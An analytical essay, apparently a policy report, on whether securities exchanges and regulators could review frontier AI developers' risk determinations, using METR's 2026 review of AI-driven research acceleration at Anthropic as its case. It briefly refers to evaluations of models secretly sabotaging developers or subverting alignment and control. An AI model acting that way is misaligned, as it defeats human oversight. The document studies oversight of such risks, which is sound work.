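Courts read "the public interest" more narrowly than the phrase suggests, so it may not cover every danger from AI. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted the commission, FERC's predecessor, to prohibit employment discrimination by the power and gas companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that the phrase takes its meaning from the purposes of the statute that contains it. The commission could keep companies from passing the costs of illegal discrimination on to their customers, because setting fair rates was its job, but it had no general authority to prohibit the discrimination itself.

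AI risk can be divided in a similar way. Suppose a developer could spend $300 million on a safeguard against hacking. The safeguard would save the developer $100 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and save hospitals and other victims $2 billion that the developer would never have to pay. Buying it would leave the developer's shareholders $200 million worse off, even though it is worth buying for society as a whole.

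Requiring the developer to disclose its choice could help investors, who might want to know about the $100 million risk. A requirement to buy the safeguard would be much harder to justify under a law about securities markets, because it would mainly help the victims. An investor whose fund also owns shares in the hospitals might disagree, since that investor bears some of the $2 billion. The SEC's decision on LTSE's filing could depend on whether the standards require companies to describe their safeguards or to adopt particular ones.

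### The Nasdaq board diversity case

The main precedent is *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC*, which the full Fifth Circuit decided 9–8 on December 11, 2024. The case concerned Nasdaq rules that the SEC had approved in August 2021. The rules required most Nasdaq-listed companies to publish annual statistics on their directors' race, gender and sexual orientation. Companies also generally needed at least two directors from specified groups or had to explain why they didn't have them. Nasdaq did not plan to judge the explanations, so a company could comply without changing its board.

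Two advocacy groups challenged the SEC's approval. A three-judge panel upheld the approval in 2023, but the full court reheard the case and vacated it.

Judge Andrew Oldham wrote for the majority that Congress passed the Act mainly to protect investors and the economy from speculation, manipulation and fraud, and to promote competition in securities trading. A rule has to relate to purposes like these. The SEC had relied on many investors' interest in the information and treated disclosure as a central aim of the Act. Oldham answered that the Act does not exist to make companies disclose whatever some investors want to know.

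He went through the clauses of section 6(b)(5) in turn. He took "just and equitable principles of trade" to concern ethical conduct, for example, and knew of no custom in the securities business that obliged a company to explain the makeup of its board. He read the general words about investors and the public interest in light of the narrower ones before them. He also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance.

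Judge Stephen Higginson wrote the dissent for the other eight judges. He emphasized that Nasdaq, a private company, had proposed the rules and that Congress had given the SEC only a limited role in reviewing them. The record contained substantial evidence that investors, including large institutions, wanted the information and used it to decide how to invest and vote. In his view, such disclosure was consistent with the Act, so the SEC had to approve the rules whether or not the commissioners or the judges liked the policy.

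Higginson would let an exchange experiment unless its rule conflicts with the Act, while Oldham would first require a link to one of the Act's purposes, which investor demand alone does not supply. Oldham has a strong argument in section 6(b)(5), which expressly prohibits rules on unrelated matters. His list of purposes is more debatable, since Congress put "protect investors" in the same paragraph and investors can lose money on a stock without fraud.

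Nasdaq did not seek further review. The decision binds only courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but the Act lets a person harmed by an SEC order sue where they live or have their main place of business. A challenger based in Texas could therefore challenge an approval of LTSE's standards in the Fifth Circuit. If the SEC rejected the standards, LTSE could appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which has not adopted Oldham's reading.

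### Does AI risk disclosure differ?

LTSE's best argument is that AI risk can cost shareholders money in ways that are easy to trace. The SEC had found the research inconclusive on whether diverse boards improve a company's performance, so it relied on investors' interest in board diversity. A developer's safeguards have a more direct effect on its business. In June, for example, Anthropic temporarily disabled two models because of export controls and could not sell them in the meantime. When it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic devoted 90 pages of its SEC filing to risk and told investors that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

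The examination also relates to fraud in a way that Nasdaq's statistics did not. A company may attract investors by calling its models safe, and an outsider who tests that claim makes it harder to mislead them. Financial audits rest on the same reasoning. Oldham accepted that preventing fraud is one of the Act's central purposes, so LTSE could make this argument without asking the Fifth Circuit to depart from its ruling. LTSE could add that publishing AI safety policies is already an established practice among frontier developers, and that California requires it of large ones.

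Opponents can also cite the 90 pages against the exchange's rule. Federal securities law already made Anthropic disclose its important risks, and lying to investors is illegal, so an exchange may need to explain what its own rule would add. Opponents could also argue that protecting investors is a pretext. The press release announcing the filing has "AI Safety" in its headline, and the worst outcomes the standards might help prevent would mostly harm people who own no shares in the company.

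Opponents could also invoke the major questions doctrine. Senators have spent months negotiating over whether the government should be able to block unsafe models, and a court could doubt that Congress settled part of that question decades ago in a law about stock exchanges. LTSE could reply that its standards would not block any model and that no company has to list there. But Nasdaq's rules also let companies explain why they did not comply, and a court still vacated the SEC's approval of them. Section 6(b)(5) has no exception for small exchanges or for companies that agree to a rule.

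The SEC's approval of LTSE's earlier policies helps the exchange somewhat. Those policies cover stakeholders and the environment, subjects at least as far from fraud as AI safety. IR Magazine reported that the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, welcomed them at the time. But the SEC approved them in 2019, five years before the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Under that ruling, the council's support would not help much by itself.

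A standard that made companies report AI risks to their own finances, and had someone check those reports, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld even in the Fifth Circuit, though one that dictated safeguards would probably fail there. The D.C. Circuit has also been wary of such rules. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), it struck down an SEC rule that barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. The court thought the SEC had moved from disclosure into corporate governance, which is mostly a matter for the states. However, the SEC had imposed that rule on the exchanges, whereas LTSE is proposing its own.

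### Who would have to comply

Even if courts upheld the standards, they would bind only companies that chose to list on LTSE, and in March 2026 there were three. The first two, the software companies Twilio and Asana, joined in 2021 and kept their listings on the New York Stock Exchange. Losing an LTSE listing would have embarrassed them, but investors could still have traded their shares.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The company's market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion. LTSE's standards would not apply to Anthropic unless it also listed there. A developer with strong safeguards might do so to reassure investors, while one with weak safeguards would have good reason not to.

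Other exchanges compete for listings by offering different rules. The day before the news of LTSE's filing, Traders Magazine's *Texas Stock Exchange Files Proposed Rules to Raise IPO Standards* (2026) reported that another new exchange wanted to ease shareholder vote requirements for certain acquisitions and let already-listed companies adopt dual-class share structures, which typically give some shareholders more votes than others. A company that disliked LTSE's AI standards could list on another exchange, whereas a brokerage can't opt out of FINRA and a power company can't opt out of NERC.

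LTSE can try to influence companies that will never list with it by petitioning the SEC. On September 30, 2025, it asked the SEC to let all public companies report their finances twice a year instead of quarterly, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC Receives Petition to Scrap Quarterly Financial Reporting* (2025) describes. LTSE has since announced that the idea reached the proposal stage at the SEC. LTSE could also petition for AI disclosure. It would then be asking the SEC to use its own power over public companies rather than to approve an exchange's rule.

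The reporting petition was an easier request, though, because the SEC's leaders had already endorsed the change and it would reduce companies' work. The SEC has been less eager to defend new disclosure duties. It adopted climate-risk disclosure rules in March 2024 and stopped defending them in court a year later.

The SEC would not have to judge a model's risk at any stage. In reviewing the filing, it would decide whether an exchange may require an examination. If LTSE later delisted a company for failing one, the company could appeal to the SEC, which would apply the narrow test in section 19(f). For example, if LTSE delisted a developer because the examiner reported that it had skipped cyberattack tests it had promised in its policy, the SEC would decide whether the developer had skipped them and whether LTSE had followed its own rules. The developer could win the appeal by producing the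 test records, even if the tests had shown its model was dangerous.

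## Applying the standards of review to one AI risk decision: Anthropic and METR

Under the Long-Term Stock Exchange's proposal, the SEC would never have to decide whether a developer had judged its own models correctly. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, tried to answer that question at Anthropic between August and November 2026. It examined whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross a threshold in the company's safety framework. Anthropic had concluded in August that the threshold had not been crossed. METR thought that it might have been, and on November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

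### The threshold and the August report

AI models now help to build their successors. If this speeds up progress enough, dangerous abilities could arrive before a developer has safeguards ready. Anthropic's threshold is an early warning of this, and it applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

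Anthropic revised this threshold between its first periodic risk report in February and its second in August, according to the list of policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but less confidently than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to register further improvement.

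In the public version, Anthropic conceded that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the comparison was with the speed of the work without AI. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

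METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with that indicator, but nobody could measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

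### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

METR published that review on November 5, together with a broader study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data, but no payment.

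Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a pace near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

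METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. This complicates comparison with the August report, which was about AI's contribution alone. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, again just below two. This calculation ignores whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025. Before deciding whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, a reviewer would have to decide whether it applies to the total acceleration or only to AI's contribution.

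Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help rivals speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

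Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in an amended S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore did not concede that METR was right about the July models. In Cotra's reading of METR's study and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold.

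### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's terms at Anthropic improved during the year, but its review of another part of the August report, on the danger that models might act against their developer's wishes, followed an older agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they saw only the company's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

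METR controlled the methods and conclusions of the study of research acceleration. Anthropic could redact non-public information and refuse individual requests, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR received more access than it expected. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic did not offer them.

In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company uses outsiders. Some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic lets evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic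 is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Six people from one evaluator, Apollo Research, will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work publicly as essential. Another evaluator, Transluce, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

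Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but welcomed it because the partners were credible and OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

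Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks even the stronger arrangement is inadequate. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published findings that contradicted part of Anthropic's report. Those findings are some evidence of METR's independence, but they don't give it any power over Anthropic.

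### Five ways to review the August conclusion

If the law had required Anthropic to submit for review its August conclusion that its models had not reached the threshold, the reviewer might have applied five tests from the securities and grid cases.

| Test | Where it comes from | What the reviewer would ask | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *De novo* review | SEC review of FINRA's penalties | Had the models crossed the threshold? | Internal scores, training data, interviews and ideally the models |
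| Due weight | FERC review of NERC's standards | Did Anthropic explain its technical basis, and does that answer the remaining doubts? | The private report and the data behind each estimate |
| Any rational explanation | Moot's proposal for FERC | Did Anthropic consider the relevant evidence and give reasons that fit it? | The report and what Anthropic knew when it wrote it |
| Duty to examine | The court ruling on OCC's capital plan | Did the body that accepted the conclusion check the analysis? | That body's own work |
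| Verification with recorded reasons | The grid's substation standard | Did Anthropic follow the verifier's advice or justify rejecting it? | The advice and a written answer |

A reviewer deciding afresh would probably have concluded, much as METR did, that the models might have crossed the threshold. She would still need a rule for how likely a crossing must be to count against Anthropic. If she put the chance at 45%, Anthropic would win under the SEC's usual standard of "more likely than not". It would lose if it had to rule out a crossing, which OpenAI failed to do for its Astra model. The second rule suits an early warning better, because a warning issued only once a crossing is probable may come too late. METR's central estimate would not settle the question, since it describes the pace in October, and the pace in July may have been lower.

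Under a due-weight test, the reviewer would give some credit to Anthropic's reasons for thinking the central estimate too high. But Anthropic's best tests had saturated, one indicator stood at 1.97, and Anthropic itself considered a crossing of the threshold plausible. FERC rejected the western grid's reserve standard over similar doubts, even though the statute entitled that region's experts to due weight, an entitlement Anthropic lacks. The reviewer would probably accept that catastrophic risk was low but send the conclusion about the threshold back for more evidence.

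The private version of the report would probably have passed Moot's test. Anthropic had a central estimate below two and a reason to think that estimate was too high, and it stated the uncertainty frankly. The public version is weaker because "not yet by a factor of 2" leaves out the uncertainty.

The result would have been the opposite for Anthropic's February report. It concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. Anthropic relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". Fresh review would have upheld the February conclusion, but a reviewer who looked only at Anthropic's reasoning should have sent it back. So a deferential test is not always easier for a developer to pass.

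Whoever accepted Anthropic's conclusion would have the duty to examine it. A federal agency that had read only the public report would fail for the same reason the SEC did when it took OCC's word. METR would meet the standard because it did its own calculations with internal data. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues is harder to judge, because they relied entirely on Anthropic's report, but the court had allowed the SEC to review OCC's analysis critically instead of doing its own.

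An agency could not satisfy this duty just by citing METR. METR's published study omits most of the key evidence, so the agency would be relying on experts whose work it had not seen, as the SEC mistakenly did with OCC's consultants. The agency would need the unredacted version. In the second OCC review, the objectors also saw confidential material after signing an agreement. Giving outsiders that access would be harder here because those best able to criticize Anthropic's analysis include its competitors, and Anthropic redacted the evidence to keep it from them.

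Under the substation standard, METR's disagreement alone would not have changed the result. Anthropic would have had 60 days to accept METR's advice or record technical reasons for rejecting it, and an auditor could later have judged those reasons. The arguments in the private report would probably have been enough to avoid a violation. This standard comes closest to what happened, except that no rule required Anthropic to respond to METR and no regulator could audit the response. It would also have required Anthropic to address METR's point about July, whereas Anthropic's November statement was about the future.

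### Review times and release dates

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in use by June, and released Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Counting only these models, the gaps between releases were roughly four, three and two months.

| Review | Time from submission or publication |
|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6 | 29 days |
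| METR on the automated research section of the August report | 83 days |
| SEC on FINRA's day-trading rule | 106 days |
| FERC on NextEra's penalty | 113 days |
| FERC on the western reserve standard | 19 months |
| SEC on Newport's expulsion | 22 months |

The sabotage report concerned whether a model might secretly undermine its developer's work. METR (2026) finished reviewing the February 11 version by March 12, when Opus 4.6 was still a recent model. If METR had taken as long as FERC did in the western reserve case, it would have finished in September of the following year.

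Even METR's faster work came late for the July models. METR published its view 113 days after July 15, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 by then. The delay is longer if measured from when employees get access, and from that point a model can help build its successor before the public hears of it. Brinsa argues that if AI is speeding up research, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

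METR saved some time by beginning work at Anthropic two days before the August report came out, so it was already collecting data while others read the report. The SEC usually has to wait for a filing or an appeal. An evaluator with continuous access could examine a risk determination as the developer makes it, much as a bank supervisor can ask about a loan before the annual accounts appear. A formal appeal would still take longer, because both sides need a chance to respond.

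METR's speed also depends on cooperation. Anthropic voluntarily supplied the data and made staff available for interviews, whereas Saad and OCC fought their cases for years. A developer ordered to withdraw a profitable model would have similar reasons to fight.

### Which tier does a developer occupy?

Developers resemble SROs in that they write the thresholds they apply, but FINRA and NERC write rules for other companies, while Anthropic's policy governs only Anthropic. In the August decision, Anthropic was judging its own conduct and would have had to pay for any extra safeguards. Its position was therefore like that of a brokerage deciding whether a product suits a customer, or a utility deciding whether a substation is critical.

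FERC gives NERC due weight for reasons that do not apply to Anthropic. NERC is independent of the companies it regulates, stakeholders vote on its standards, and FERC must approve them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust provides some independence from management, but no agency approves the Trust's decisions, and competitors and customers have no vote on the thresholds.

FERC has trusted individual power companies much less. It let owners assess their own substations only if an outside party verified the assessments, and it eventually required an enforcement body to confirm every cold-weather exemption. The D.C. Circuit likewise gave little weight to the exchanges' statements about their own data fees. If Congress created an independent SRO for AI, an agency could reasonably defer to the SRO's technical judgment about a benchmark, but that would not be a reason for the SRO to defer to the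 developer.

However, Anthropic's incentives were less one-sided than a utility's. Crossing the threshold could bring costs and delay, but fast progress also appeals to investors, and the company announced the crossing in a document written for them. A reviewer should therefore not assume that a developer's errors will always understate its progress.

### The case for trusting developers more

Developers have the best evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clearer with unreleased models included, and he reports that the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outside reviewer without the unreleased models' scores could easily have reached the wrong answer. This is a strong argument for giving reviewers access to the scores, but reviewers with access need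 not defer to the developer. FERC would give no weight to NERC's expertise until NERC had put its reasons on the record, and a reviewer could ask the same of a developer.

The methods are also unsettled. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In a separate measure, METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside check of that measure, found that the rate at which this length doubles changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3.

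When reasonable analysts can get either 1.1 or 2.9 from similar data, a reviewer should hesitate to replace a developer's method with one she prefers. But the developer could also use that freedom to pick a method that keeps its result below the threshold. A regulator could let the developer choose its method but require it to commit to that choice before seeing the results, much as the revised substation standard would make owners document their methods.

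Outside reviewers also make mistakes. METR (2026) studied how much AI helps programmers by having them do some tasks without it. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out such tasks would make AI look less useful than it was. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. These errors are a good reason not to give one evaluator the final decision, but a weaker reason to give it to the developer, whose August report also had problems.

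### Few firms, secrets and irreversible harm

A reviewer could examine every important risk determination because there are so few frontier developers, whereas FERC expects to audit only a sample of substation owners. There are also few qualified evaluators. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, but losing access to either would seriously damage its work. An evaluator in that position might soften its criticism to keep its access. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

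Secrecy is a more serious problem here than on the grid. FERC and NERC can inspect the substation owners' secret evidence, whereas METR saw Anthropic's only because the company agreed. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions because he thinks METR's study would not have been available without them, and he supports the writer Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could let public officials see the evidence without revealing it to rival developers.

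Each additional reader gives thieves another target. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive information, but it called both near misses. Letting evaluators work on the developer's premises reduces this risk, as on-site review does for substation owners.

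Mistakes about AI may also be harder to undo. Engineers can restore power after a blackout and study what failed, although they can't bring back anyone who died, but nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied. The larger the possible harm, the less doubt it should take to trigger safeguards. Suppose extra safeguards cost $100 million, and failing to notice a real crossing would cause $10 billion of harm on average. The safeguards are then worth buying if the chance of a crossing is above 1%, so a crossing that is "plausible", in Anthropic's own word, would be enough to justify them. If the harm were only $200 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%. METR's finding that the July models posed little catastrophic risk supports a harm estimate closer to the second figure for those models, but it is much weaker evidence about the models they were helping to build.
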